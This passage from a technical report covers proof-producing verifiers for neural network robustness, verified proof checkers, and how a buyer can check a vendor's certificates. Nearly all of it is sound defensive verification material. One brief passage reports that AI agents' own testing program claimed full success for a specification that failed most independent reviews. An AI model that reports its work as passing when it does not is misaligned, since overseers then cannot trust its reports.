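The largest networks that PICID's developers tried were the MNIST networks, which have up to 1,024 neurons and about 400,000 parameters. PICID cannot yet handle a property that contains "or", so the developers split each robustness question into nine, one for each rival digit. An image counts as certified only if all nine proofs succeed, so 204 accepted proofs could certify at most 22 images.

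General-purpose solvers are no substitute for dedicated neural network verifiers. The SMT solver cvc5 can also write Alethe proofs, but it did not solve any ACAS Xu queries in two hours.

### Recording only the splits

Duong and colleagues handle larger networks by recording only the neuron states at each leaf, without multipliers. Their checker, APTPchecker, reads the weights from the ONNX file, turns each leaf into a mixed-integer problem and uses Gurobi to check whether it has a solution. If an entire branch has no solution, the checker can skip its leaves.

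The comparison used 400 robustness properties that hold, spread over 16 networks with 27,000 to 1.7 million parameters. NeuralSAT had 1,000 seconds per property to verify it, write the proof and have the proof checked, and it completed 363. Marabou, with its own proofs and checker, completed 70, including only one of the 200 properties of convolutional networks. The comparison covers the verifiers as well as the checkers, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the proof format.

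The same format works for α,β-CROWN. Duong and colleagues modified the tool to write out its splits, and APTPchecker could read the result without changes. Across two configurations of each verifier, the checker confirmed 93.7% to 99.4% of the proofs.

α,β-CROWN's proofs had 230 leaves on average, and NeuralSAT's had 95. But NeuralSAT's leaves were harder, with about 600 neurons still undecided on average, compared with about 410 for α,β-CROWN. Gurobi may have to split on these neurons itself, in which case APTPchecker repeats part of the verifier's search. The failed checks ran out of time, either because the tree was very large (the largest had more than 10,000 leaves) or because single leaves were too hard. APTPchecker's results also depend on Gurobi's arithmetic, which is subject to rounding error.

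Nobody has compared the two approaches directly. PICID's developers expect NeuralSAT to be faster and to produce much less detailed proofs, but technical problems kept them from running its proof output.

### Proving a smaller network instead

Yizhak Elboher and colleagues propose a different way to shrink proofs in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. The verifier replaces the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. One part of the proof shows that the smaller network is safe, and the other shows that its possible outputs include all of the original's.

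The replacement merges neurons with similar ranges. Suppose one neuron's output stays between 0.4 and 0.5 over the input box, another's stays between 0.42 and 0.5, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 3. Together they contribute between 2.06 and 2.5 to that neuron's input. The smaller network drops both neurons and adds an unknown number from this range instead. A program checking that part of the proof only has to confirm the ranges and the sum.

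If the verifier finds a counterexample for the smaller network that doesn't hold for the original, it restores some of the detail and tries again. It writes a proof only after reaching an unsat verdict, so it produces no proofs for failed attempts. The method would combine Marabou's proofs with the merging technique in the verifier CORA. Elboher and colleagues describe it as work in progress and leave implementation and testing for later, so there are no figures yet on how much it saves.

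### Evidence from bound propagation

Two systems from 2026 check bound propagation, the main computation in α,β-CROWN. *TorchLean*, whose authors include two members of the α,β-CROWN team, defines a certificate containing the limits on each neuron, the linear bounds for each layer and the slopes α that the verifier chose. The certificate can also record which neurons a split has fixed. A Lean program recalculates each step and accepts the certificate only if the bounds agree.

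On 30 robustness problems for MNIST networks, α-CROWN, which is bound propagation with tuned slopes but no splits, proved 13 in 7.7 seconds on a graphics processor. The Lean program, which used ordinary floating-point numbers to save time, proved 6 in 14.2 seconds. *TorchLean* also has an exact model of float32 arithmetic, but with it one step in the design of a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python.

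*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which proves bounds without revealing the network's weights. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a calculation is correct that keep the numbers in it secret. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the vendor to one set of weights. The vendor then runs CROWN in whole-number arithmetic and proves that each step was correct for those weights.

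PANDA saves effort by leaving searches out of the proof. For a curved activation function such as the sigmoid, CROWN searches for a straight line that stays above the curve over some range. The proof only has to show that the line does not fall below the curve at up to four points: the two ends of the range and the two points where the curve is as steep as the line. The gap between line and curve is always smallest at one of these points.

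The largest networks in the tests had 2.9 million parameters. With ReLU neurons, CROWN took 0.44 seconds per image. PANDA took 226 seconds on one core to produce a 17-megabyte proof, which took just under ten seconds to check. For sigmoid and tanh networks, producing a proof took about 330 seconds and checking it took 14. PANDA proved every claim that CROWN had certified.

A buyer who has the weights has little reason to use PANDA, since rerunning CROWN is about 20 times faster than checking the proof. It is useful when the vendor will not share them. PANDA's proofs also establish less than PICID's. They apply to a version of the network with numbers rounded to 14 bits, and Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of this rounding but did not prove a limit on it. PANDA cannot split into cases, so it proves only what CROWN can prove in one pass. The code Zhong and colleagues timed left out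 the secrecy layer, which they expect to increase proving time by a small constant factor.

### The gap to the competition

The table compares these systems with α,β-CROWN's results on the CIFAR-100 benchmark in the 2026 competition, where it returned unsat on 127 of 200 problems.

| System | Largest network (parameters) | Time per problem | Evidence for unsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICID | 400,000 | 58 s to verify, 9 s to check | full proof, checked exactly |
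| Marabou with minimised proofs | 575,000 | 1,583 s to verify, 266 s to check | full proof, checked by Marabou's checker |
| NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | 1.7 million | up to 1,000 s in total | splits, with leaves solved by Gurobi |
| PANDA | 2.9 million | 226 s to prove, 10 s to check | bounds for a rounded network |
| α,β-CROWN in the competition | 3.8 million | up to about 100 s | none |

On this benchmark, the largest network given to α,β-CROWN has about ten times as many parameters as the largest network with full, exactly checked proofs. The competition also includes much larger networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the largest, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, and the tools had an average of 20 minutes for each of its 18 problems.

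Parameter count is only a rough measure of difficulty, because proof length depends more on the number of splits. Marabou needed about 13,000 leaves per query for ACAS Xu networks with 13,000 parameters, while NeuralSAT needed 95 on average for networks with up to 1.7 million. NeuralSAT's stronger bounds rule out large cases at once, and its proofs rely on Gurobi for the hardest remaining work. In the worst case, each additional neuron to split on doubles the number of leaves.

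α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from handling many cases together. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the tool bounds tens of thousands of them simultaneously on a graphics processor. The tool calculates in rounded numbers. It needs only the final bound for each case, so it does not have to keep the multipliers used to compute that bound.

Storing the multipliers would be possible but would take a lot of space. Suppose the tool closes 100,000 cases on a network with 5,000 ReLU neurons. With two equations per neuron, as in Marabou's encoding, each case needs about 10,000 multipliers. At four bytes each, the multipliers take up 40 kilobytes per case and 4 gigabytes in total.

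The limits on each neuron also need certificates. There are 10,000 limits, two per neuron. If the verifier computes them once, before the first split, all the cases can share their certificates, which add at most another 0.4 gigabytes to the proof. If it computes new limits in every case, the proof could become thousands of times larger. A verifier that writes proofs may therefore do better with weaker limits, even though it then has to check more cases.

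The multipliers don't have to be exact, because a checker can repair small errors with worst-case values, as described earlier. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a solver-independent format that stores the multipliers as fractions. It also describes how to simplify the certificates to keep the files compact.

The pieces of a full proof for α,β-CROWN thus exist separately. Duong and colleagues record the verifier's splits, and *TorchLean* has a format for the bounds within each case. The *TorchLean* results on MNIST cover only bound propagation without splits, so they do not show whether the two would work together on a large search.

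### How SAT solvers made proofs routine

SAT solvers had the same problem earlier, since they also return "unsat" after a long search that nobody can inspect. Proof output is now common practice for them. The four conditions from the SAT ReLU example are enough to show how the widely used LRAT format works:

1. p or q
2. p or not q
3. not p or q
4. not p or not q

The proof adds two lines. Line 5 states "p" and cites lines 1 and 2. If p were false, line 1 would require q to be true, which would make line 2 false. Line 6 states a contradiction and cites lines 5, 3 and 4. Since p is true by line 5, line 3 requires q to be true, which makes line 4 false.

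The citations make the check easy. An older format, DRAT, leaves them out, so the checker has to search for the lines that justify each step. Neural network proofs involve the same choice, since they can list only the splits or include the multipliers as well.

The developers of CaDiCaL reported in 2023 that checking an LRAT proof can take less time than solving the problem. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a checker with a machine-checked correctness proof that is as fast as the best unverified one on a single thread and faster on eight. Philipp also found errors in four solvers, including the widely used z3, that caused them to wrongly report "unsat". A fifth solver produced valid proofs, but for a different problem from the one it was given.

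Neural network verifiers cannot fully copy this success, because a step in their proofs may add up thousands of weighted terms, while a step in a SAT proof usually involves a few true-or-false variables and no rounding. However, Philipp extended z3 to write certificates that combine LRAT-style citations for logic with Farkas multipliers for arithmetic, and PICID's proofs work in essentially the same way.

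Even SAT solvers lose speed when they have to prove their answers. Mallob, the strongest entry in the parallel track of the 2026 SAT competition, solved 300 problems on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Its developers also entered a version that checks its own proofs while it runs. In its own account, *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the research group SAtRes reports that this version performed significantly worse but gave extremely high confidence in every result. Proof checking may not explain the whole difference, because this version also used the SAT solver CaDiCaL instead of Kissat.

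The group has also developed PalRUP, a proof format that lets many processors write and check parts of one proof in parallel. Neural network verifiers will need something similar, because PICID's longer checking times on 16 cores suggest that adding processors only to the search can move the delay to the checker.

### Are proofs too slow to require?

Checking time is not much of an obstacle for a buyer, who checks the certificates once for each version of the network. The CIFAR-10 classifier from the first section has 6,604 certificates. If each took 173 seconds to check, PICID's average on ACAS Xu, the whole set would take 13 days on one core or about five hours on 64. Even if a larger network made each check ten times slower, the set would take just over two days on 64 cores.

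Producing a proof is the harder part. No published system has produced full, exactly checked proofs for the larger image classifiers in the competition. Marabou succeeded on only one of 200 convolutional problems, which suggests that a vendor could not simply switch to a verifier that produces detailed proofs. If VNN-COMP had required a full proof with every unsat verdict in 2026, most of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 unsat results would probably have lacked one.

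A vendor does not need proofs while it is developing the network. Duong and colleagues suggest using the fastest verifier during development and a slower method that produces simpler proofs once all the properties hold. The fast run makes the slow one easier because it has already found a set of splits that works. The slow run then only has to compute multipliers for each leaf, and since the leaves are independent, the vendor can spread them over as many machines as it has.

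The computing time then depends mainly on the number of leaves. With 230 leaves, the average for α,β-CROWN in Duong and colleagues' tests, a solver could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under an hour on 64 cores. A million leaves would take the same cores about 108 days. Requiring proofs is therefore realistic today for networks that a verifier can settle with a few hundred or a few thousand splits. The requirement would also give vendors a reason to train networks that need fewer splits.

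## What has to be trusted in a proof checker

A buyer who checks a proof has to trust the checker's code instead of the verifier's. But Philipp found soundness faults in three checkers, including drat-trim, which is widely used for SAT proofs.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to guarantee its conclusion. For a typical robustness proof, it has at least seven parts.

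| Part | How a fault could let a false verdict through |
|---|---|
| Reader of the network file | It gets a weight wrong, so the proof is about a different network |
| Reader of the property file | It takes "at least as high" for "higher", so ties no longer count as counterexamples |
| Checking code | It overlooks a missing case |
| Arithmetic | Rounding produces a contradiction where there is none |
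| Code that reports the result | It prints "accepted" for a rejected proof |
| Compiler | It turns correct source code into faulty machine code |
| Machine and operating system | A memory error changes a number during the check |

Floating-point rounding can make a checker accept an invalid proof, even when the sum is short. Suppose the constants at one leaf of a proof add up to 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ − 0.5. The exact sum is 0.5, and 0 ≤ 0.5 is not a contradiction. A checker that adds from left to right in float64 gets −0.5 and wrongly accepts the leaf.

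Developers can prove the checking code correct in a theorem prover, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, so that the code itself no longer has to be trusted. The buyer still has to trust the prover's core, which checks each step of the proof, and the specification, which defines what the checker should do.

The other parts usually still have to be trusted, and Philipp's tests show that faults in them can go undetected. Philipp put six deliberate faults into the code that prints the verdict, and all six passed formal verification at first. One made the checker print "verified" for every proof it rejected. Philipp also put 18 faults into a file reader, and 15 got past the original tests. Three of those 15 could have led to false verdicts, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to".

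The compiler doesn't have to be trusted if the checker's correctness proof covers its machine code, as it does for cake_lpr, another verified checker for SAT proofs. Philipp's checker relies on an ordinary compiler but runs about eight times faster than cake_lpr.

### A verified checker for Marabou's proofs

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that computes in floating point, and nobody has proved it correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes a replacement written in the theorem prover Imandra. Imandra programs are written in a subset of OCaml and can use exact numbers, so the developers could run the same program that they proved correct.

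Their theorem is about a query with a table of equations A, lower and upper limits l and u for every variable, and a list C of ReLU constraints:

If the checker accepts a proof tree for (A, l, u, C), then no s satisfies As = 0, l ≤ s ≤ u and every constraint in C.

At the leaves, the theorem rests on Farkas' lemma. Earlier formal proofs of the lemma's matrix form depend on large libraries about matrices. Desmartin and colleagues instead wrote every equation and limit as a linear polynomial, so x₁ ≤ 1 becomes 1 − x₁ ≥ 0. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂ of the earlier tiny network, a counterexample would make each of the three terms below at least zero:

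(1 − x₁) + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ − 1.5) = −0.5.

Non-negative numbers cannot add up to −0.5, so there is no counterexample. In this form, the checker only has to add lists of coefficients, which made the proof easier to automate. The soundness theorem needs only the easy direction of the lemma, and its proof is nearly 200 lines long, including the auxiliary steps. Desmartin and colleagues also had to prove that the polynomials describe the same problem as the original table and limits.

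For the rest of the tree, they proved that a split never loses a solution, because every solution belongs to the active or the inactive case. The checker also confirms that each split refers to a ReLU constraint in the query, since a forger could otherwise split on two unrelated variables and leave part of the region unchecked. A preprint of this work, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024), proved that the arithmetic at the leaves was correct but proved only some of the facts about the tree.

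The new checker and the original both accepted all 456 proofs in the tests. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Benchmark | Proofs | Marabou's search | Original checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (137 ReLU neurons) | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation (32 ReLU neurons) | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

Checking a proof in Imandra therefore took nearly five times as long as finding it. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and the use of lists, where a program must step through the first 499 entries to reach the 500th. Exact arithmetic alone does not have to be this slow. Carcara, the checker used for PICID's proofs, also uses exact arithmetic, and on ACAS Xu it took less time than PICID's search.

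The theorem leaves out two important steps. The first is the use of lemmas for bounds that depend on a ReLU. The checker can process these lemmas, but Desmartin and colleagues have not proved that part of the code correct. They switched the lemmas off in Marabou for the tests, although Marabou needs them for larger networks.

The other omission is the link between the proof and the network file. Marabou's proof includes the table, limits and constraints, and the theorem takes them as given, so the checker would not detect a weight that Marabou had misread. Desmartin and colleagues plan to fix this with a verified translation from a higher-level language.

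### Shared formats and outside solvers

PICID's developers chose the Alethe format because several existing programs can check it, including Carcara and the theorem prover Isabelle, and did not write a checker of their own. Isac and colleagues used only Carcara in their tests, and nobody has formally verified it. A buyer who did not want to rely on Carcara could try to replay the same proof in Isabelle.

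These programs check proofs about formulas and do not read ONNX files, so the buyer also has to confirm that the formulas describe the delivered network. APTPchecker, by Duong and colleagues, does read the ONNX file and can be much smaller than the verifiers whose proofs it checks, but its trusted base includes Gurobi, a large commercial solver whose source code is not public.

Philipp's work in Isabelle shows that a verified checker for proofs like PICID's is possible. But Philipp's checker accepts only the kind of file that the program verifier Verus produces, so it cannot yet read PICID's proofs.

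### Verifying the certifier instead

The alternative is to prove once that the program that issues certificates is correct, so that no certificate needs its own proof. Desmartin and colleagues consider this nearly infeasible for a mature verifier such as Marabou. Tobler and colleagues made it feasible by choosing a much simpler method.

To compute a Lipschitz constant, their certifier needs an upper limit on how much each layer's weight matrix M can stretch its input. Leino's certifier, on which theirs is based, approaches this number from below, so Tobler and colleagues use a method called Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. It starts with M₀ = M and repeatedly computes

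Mₖ₊₁ = MₖᵀMₖ.

Each step squares the matrix's largest stretch. A matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never less than its largest stretch. After n steps, the program computes the Frobenius norm of Mₙ, then takes the square root n more times to undo the squaring.

For example, let M double the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged, so its largest stretch is 2. The Frobenius norm of M is √5, or about 2.24. Gram iteration lowers this limit to about 2.03 after one step and 2.001 after two, and it can safely be stopped early because the limit never falls below 2. Leino's method, starting from the vector (1, 1), gives about 1.58 and then 1.96, so stopping it early would understate the stretch.

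The theorem that Tobler and colleagues proved in Dafny covers both stages of the program: if the certifier approves an output at some radius, then every input that produces this output keeps its label throughout that radius. The proof takes as axioms the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about matrices that Gram iteration uses.

Tobler and colleagues also found two programming errors in Leino's certifier that such a proof rules out. The first was in a step that scales a vector to length 1, where the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length to avoid dividing by zero. As a result, very short vectors ended up shorter than 1, and the final constant was too small. Tobler and colleagues exploited the first error by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which does not meaningfully change the network's true sensitivity. Leino's certifier then reported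 that 98.42% of the MNIST test images were both certified and correctly labelled at a radius of 1.58, but a search found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images. The second error made the certifier approve any output that gave every class the same score, at any radius.

The verified program certifies nearly as many images as Leino's program. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, it certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for Leino's. Computing the constants for this network took 17 minutes, after which each output took about 8 milliseconds.

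However, the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and it works well only if developers train the network to have a small Lipschitz constant. Tobler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled 57.7% of the images correctly, about 30 percentage points less than the most advanced networks trained for this kind of certification.

The theorem proved in Dafny covers only the real-number model, so the false certificates that Murray later found for these networks did not reveal a mistake in the proof.

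### Work in Rocq and Lean

Murray proved the mathematics of the floating-point method in Rocq, a theorem prover formerly called Coq. The only new axioms are standard facts about matrices. An unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines issues the certificates. Murray tested it by confirming that its real-number part reproduces the results of Tobler and colleagues' certifier on three networks. Murray's proofs cover the deployed network, whereas Tobler and colleagues' verified code covers only the real-number model. Verified code for the deployed network would need to be derived from the Rocq proofs, which Murray leaves for future work.

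*TorchLean* is unusually explicit about its trusted base, listing what a user has to trust for each kind of arithmetic it can use. Lean's core cannot reason about the built-in floating-point numbers that make the checker fast, so anyone who relies on a fast check must also trust that arithmetic. For competition problems, a Python script first converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files into another format. A mistake in the script could change the problem before it reaches Lean.

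*TorchLean* describes interval bound propagation as a sound core. This method proved none of the 30 MNIST problems mentioned earlier. A simple method is easier to verify, but it may certify too little to be useful.

### How Vehicle brings verdicts into theorem provers

A verifier's result is often one step in an argument about a larger system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes Vehicle, a language for stating what a network must do. Vehicle translates the same statement into queries for a verifier such as Marabou and into definitions for four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

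Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. A neural network reads the car's current and previous sensor readings, s₁ and s₀, which measure its distance from the middle of the road. It then outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The verifier has to prove that

|c + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

The rest is algebra. Let p₁ and p₀ be the car's true positions, e₁ and e₀ the sensor errors, and w the change in the wind. The next position is 2p₁ − p₀ + c + w. Since each reading is the true position plus an error, this equals

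(c + 2s₁ − s₀) − 2e₁ + e₀ + w.

If the sensor is off by at most 0.25 and the wind changes by at most 1, the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3 units from the middle. The next reading is then below 3.25, so the same argument applies to every later step.

The theorem prover can check this algebra, but it accepts the statement about the network without proof. In Rocq and Imandra, Vehicle writes the statement as an axiom about a function whose weights the prover does not have. In Isabelle, the statement becomes a named assumption, so readers of the final theorem can see that the theorem depends on the verifier. If the verifier is wrong, the prover will still accept the theorem, even though the real car may leave the road.

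Vehicle is also part of the trusted base, because it must give the verifier and the prover the same statement. Fewer than 1,000 lines of its compiler handle each prover, while the connections to verifiers and training tools take up about 64,000 lines. Daggitt and colleagues hope to import Marabou's proofs through the Imandra checker, so that a checked proof could replace the axiom.

### Comparing the two strategies

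A proof checker is more general than a verified certifier because it can check a proof regardless of how the verifier found it. Any tool, even one with no track record, can use the checker if it writes proofs in the right format. A verified certifier works only for the networks and the method in its specification, but it doesn't need proof files, which can be very large.

A verified certifier is also much faster once it has computed its constants. Tobler and colleagues' program needs 8 milliseconds per output, while the Imandra checker needed about 25 seconds per proof, plus the time to find the proof. These times overstate the certifier's advantage, because it works well only on networks trained for it. A verifier that uses branch and bound can prove properties of ordinary networks for which a Lipschitz constant gives too loose a bound.

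When developers improve a verifier's search, for example with a better rule for choosing splits, the checker stays the same. But a new kind of proof step requires new code in the checker and a new soundness proof. With a verified certifier, nearly every improvement requires new proof work. When Murray replaced exact fractions with float64 to speed up Gram iteration, the new version needed its own proof that the limits were still high enough.

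Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that formally verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. AI tools are reducing that effort. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all of Philipp's checkers and proofs, including about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. Murray also used AI tools to develop the Rocq proofs.

Outsiders need to read the specification and the axioms, but not all of that code. For Tobler and colleagues' certifier, these are the definitions of a network and of robustness, and the three axioms. For the Imandra checker, they are the definitions of a query and of satisfying one, but the reader must also find out how the network file became that query. With an unverified checker, the reader has to examine the code itself, which is realistic only if the code is short.

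Reading a specification can be difficult too. One of Philipp's specifications failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' own program for testing it reported full success each time.

### Is a second checker as good as a verified one?

A second checker can compensate for faults in the first only if it does not share them. If each accepts one in 1,000 bad proofs and their mistakes are independent, both will accept about one in a million. If half of each checker's mistakes are shared, both will accept about one in 2,000. These averages offer little protection against someone who forges a proof deliberately, because one shared fault is enough to get it past both checkers.

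Complete independence is hard to achieve. For most formats, Philipp had separate agents write two verified checkers in different programming languages. But the agents writing the second checker read the formal theory behind the first, so a mistake in that theory could affect both. The two checkers for SAT proofs agreed on all 14,555 test cases, including about 3,200 that both correctly rejected.

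The comparison still revealed six differences in how the checkers read their input files. A checker's soundness theorem often excludes file reading, as the Imandra checker's does. A second program would also have exposed the checker that printed "verified" for rejected proofs. A formal proof of the checking logic is stronger than a second program because it covers every possible proof file, including one forged to exploit a rare fault. Few checkers have such a proof for the code that reads the network and property files, so a second program written from the format's documentation may reveal more errors there.

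## How an acquirer can rely on a vendor's certificate

A proof checker establishes a fact about formulas. An acquirer, the organisation that buys and accepts a system, needs to know something about a product, namely that small changes to its inputs will not change its answers. Getting from one to the other takes five premises:

1. The proof is valid.
2. It concerns the weights that the vendor delivered.
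3. The property file states what the contract requires.
4. The vendor did not pick the certified inputs.
5. The deployed network behaves as the real-number model does.

Suppose all five premises hold and the vendor has supplied proofs for 66% of a random sample of the acquirer's own pictures. The acquirer can then conclude that, within sampling error, at least 66% of such pictures keep their label under any change within the radius. Each premise can fail while the other four hold, so each needs its own check.

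### The proof and the weights

A proof fails if it leaves out a case or contains a sum that is not a contradiction. Anyone with an ordinary computer and a proof checker can look for these errors without the vendor's help, and an acquirer without the staff can pay a laboratory to do it. The checker should come from someone other than the vendor, but even then the acquirer relies on the checker's trusted base.

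A valid proof may apply to a different network from the one the vendor ships. An honest vendor might retrain the network after verification, perhaps to address a late complaint, and ship the new version with the old certificates. The two versions may look equivalent but differ in robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) describes an experiment with ten networks for each of two image datasets, all with the same design but different random seeds. Training stopped once a network reached a fixed accuracy. Certified robustness still varied widely, so a certificate for one training run is poor evidence about the next.

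A cryptographic hash can identify the network file. It turns a file of any length into a short code, which has 64 hexadecimal digits in the common version, SHA-256. Changing one weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. The acquirer computes the hash of the delivered network and compares it with the hash in the certificate. The ONNX format allows large networks to keep their weights in separate files, so the hash has to cover those too.

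Without a proof, a matching hash doesn't show that the verdict applies to the delivered network, because the vendor can print the delivered file's hash next to a verdict about another network. The checker solves this problem if it derives its equations from the delivered file. A proof made for other weights will then usually fail, and if it passes, it is valid for the delivered weights too. The acquirer can then use the hash to confirm that each device, after each update, holds the file whose proofs the checker accepted.

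### The property file

It is easy to apply the radius in the wrong units, which can make a certificate useless even though its proof is valid. Many image classifiers expect scaled pixels, which a program produces by dividing each value by 255, subtracting an average and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.25 for CIFAR-10). If the contract requires a radius of 2/255 in brightness but the property file applies 2/255 after the scaling, the permitted change in brightness is only 0.25 × 2/255, or half a step on the scale from 0 to 255. Digital pictures change in whole steps, so the certified region contains no picture except the original.

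A property file can contain conditions that no input meets. If the file requires a pixel to be both at least 0.6 and at most 0.5, every sound and complete verifier returns unsat for every network, and the proof is a single line of arithmetic.

The acquirer avoids both problems by writing the property files itself. A short script can produce one file per picture, provided the contract specifies the distance measure, the radius and its units, the scaling, and whether a tie counts as robust. To test the script, the acquirer can use it to write a property file for a network with a known counterexample and confirm that a verifier returns sat. The vendor can advise on the format but should not supply the files. The device must also apply the same scaling, which is easiest to ensure if the scaling is part of the network file.

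### The inputs

The CIFAR-10 classifier from the first section has certificates for 6,604 of 10,000 test pictures. Its vendor could choose 1,000 of those 6,604, report only on them and truthfully state that all 1,000 are certified.

A vendor can also inflate its figure through selection without intending to, or even realising it. Researchers often verify the first 100 pictures of a public test set, as in the experiment with random seeds. Suppose a vendor trains ten networks, each certifiably robust on 66% of pictures in general, and keeps the one that does best on those 100. Chance alone will lift its result to about 73% on average.

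The remedy depends on doing three steps in order. The vendor first delivers the network, or at least its hash. The acquirer then draws pictures at random from a collection the vendor has never seen, preferably taken with the sensors and in the conditions of actual use. The vendor produces proofs for those pictures only after that. If the certified share is 66%, the sampling error at 95% confidence is about ±3 percentage points with 1,000 pictures and about ±9 with 100.

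Only the acquirer, or a laboratory working for it, can do this. The vendor can train on the pictures once it has seen them, so the next version of the network must be tested on newly drawn pictures. The result is also a rate, so a picture that the system processes in the field has no certificate of its own unless someone runs the verifier on it then.

### The deployed network

Rounding and the order of operations can make the deployed network differ from the verified model. To check for this, the acquirer can run each certified image, and altered copies within the certified radius, with the same chip, software, number format and batch size as in deployment. If any label changes, the certificate does not hold for that device.

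A handful of ordinary pictures is enough for replay to detect the altered networks that Szász and colleagues built, because nearly every label changes in the wrong environment. But the acquirer has to test the exact configuration it will use. A more careful attacker could make the behaviour depend on both the environment and a rare input, and replay would probably miss it.

Even with replay, the acquirer therefore still needs an argument that the proved margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error. That argument also protects against the careful attacker, as long as it covers every order of operations the device may use.

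The vendor can do the calculation for the acquirer to check. Whoever has the final hardware, often a military test range, should run the replay and has to repeat it whenever a driver or software library changes.

### Four ways to treat a vendor's report

An acquirer can accept the report as it stands, rerun the vendor's verifier, run a different verifier, or check proofs. The table assumes that the acquirer uses the delivered network and its own property files for the last three options.

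| Option | Honest mistakes it can catch | Deceit it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the report | none | none |
| Rerun the vendor's verifier | wrong network file, wrong property, copying errors | invented verdicts |
| Run a different verifier | also faults that the two tools do not share | also networks that exploit a fault in only one tool |
| Check proofs | any verifier error that leads to a false verdict | any false verdict, unless the vendor can exploit a fault in the checker |

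An acquirer that reruns the vendor's verifier should download the tool from its developers, because a vendor could supply an altered copy. Even the genuine tool will reproduce any error caused by a bug in its code, such as wrongly certifying a network with overlapping pooling windows.

The cost of rerunning depends mostly on the hard cases. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 questions. Those cases alone took 832 hours, or almost five weeks on one machine. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for a rented machine with a graphics processor, they cost about $2,100. Even if all 60,000 questions had used their full time, the total would have been under $42,000, so a defence ministry can afford to rerun everything for classifiers of this size.

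The acquirer can't get an answer to every question that way, because some questions time out. The CIFAR-10 classifier has 66.04% certified accuracy, but another 6.58% of the questions timed out, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62%. A wider version of the same network has 60.28% certified accuracy and 14.33% timeouts, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. These ranges overlap, so an acquirer could not tell which network is more robust.

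An acquirer that reruns only the queries the vendor reports as certified will see fewer timeouts, because the tool has already resolved those queries once. Some may still time out on a slower machine. A timeout does not refute a certificate, so the contract should state who must do more work when one occurs. The sensible rule is to treat an unresolved input as uncertified until the vendor supplies better evidence.

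A second verifier may also prove fewer properties than the first. In the main track of the 2026 competition, PyRAT returned unsat 1,586 times, so it could have confirmed at most 80% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 unsat verdicts. A vendor who knows which second tool the acquirer will use can look for a network on which both tools fail. This is easiest if the tools share a library.

When a vendor supplies a proof, the vendor runs the search and handles any timeouts, and the acquirer only has to check the proof. Proofs are therefore the best option against deceit wherever they exist. No published system produces full, exactly checked proofs for the larger image classifiers. For those, an acquirer could ask for a record of the verifier's splits, check it with a solver, and also run an unrelated verifier. This would catch most honest mistakes but offer less protection against a vendor who has studied both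 the solver and the second verifier.

### Rechecking a random sample

An acquirer does not always have to recheck everything. If 1% of a large set of certificates are false, the probability that 300 chosen at random include none of the false ones is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If 1% of the certificates are false, the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. The size of the full set hardly affects this probability. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, 66 of the 6,604 certificates would be false, and the probability is slightly higher because the acquirer never draws the same certificate twice.

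The calculation assumes that rechecking a false certificate always exposes it. Rerunning a faulty verifier may expose none. If a second verifier can refute only half of the false certificates, the chance of finding one drops to 78%. A proof checker does better because it doesn't need a counterexample. It rejects any certificate whose proof fails, although some of those certificates may be true.

Sampling can easily miss rare errors. If 0.1% of the certificates are false, 300 rechecks have a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and the acquirer would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. If a vendor has inserted a single false certificate among 6,604, 300 rechecks have a 4.5% chance of including it. An acquirer that worries about a particular input, such as a picture of a friendly vehicle, should recheck the certificate for that input rather than rely on sampling.

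The vendor also has to hand over every certificate and proof before the sample is drawn. Otherwise it could prepare good evidence only for the certificates the acquirer asks about. An acquirer that receives ordinary proofs can usually check all of them. Sampling is more useful when each recheck requires a long verifier run, or when the vendor has to produce a special kind of proof to protect its weights.

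### When the vendor keeps the weights secret

Most of these checks need the network file, which a vendor may refuse to share. Weights are expensive to train, and Zhong and colleagues note that they can also reveal information about the training data and help attackers.

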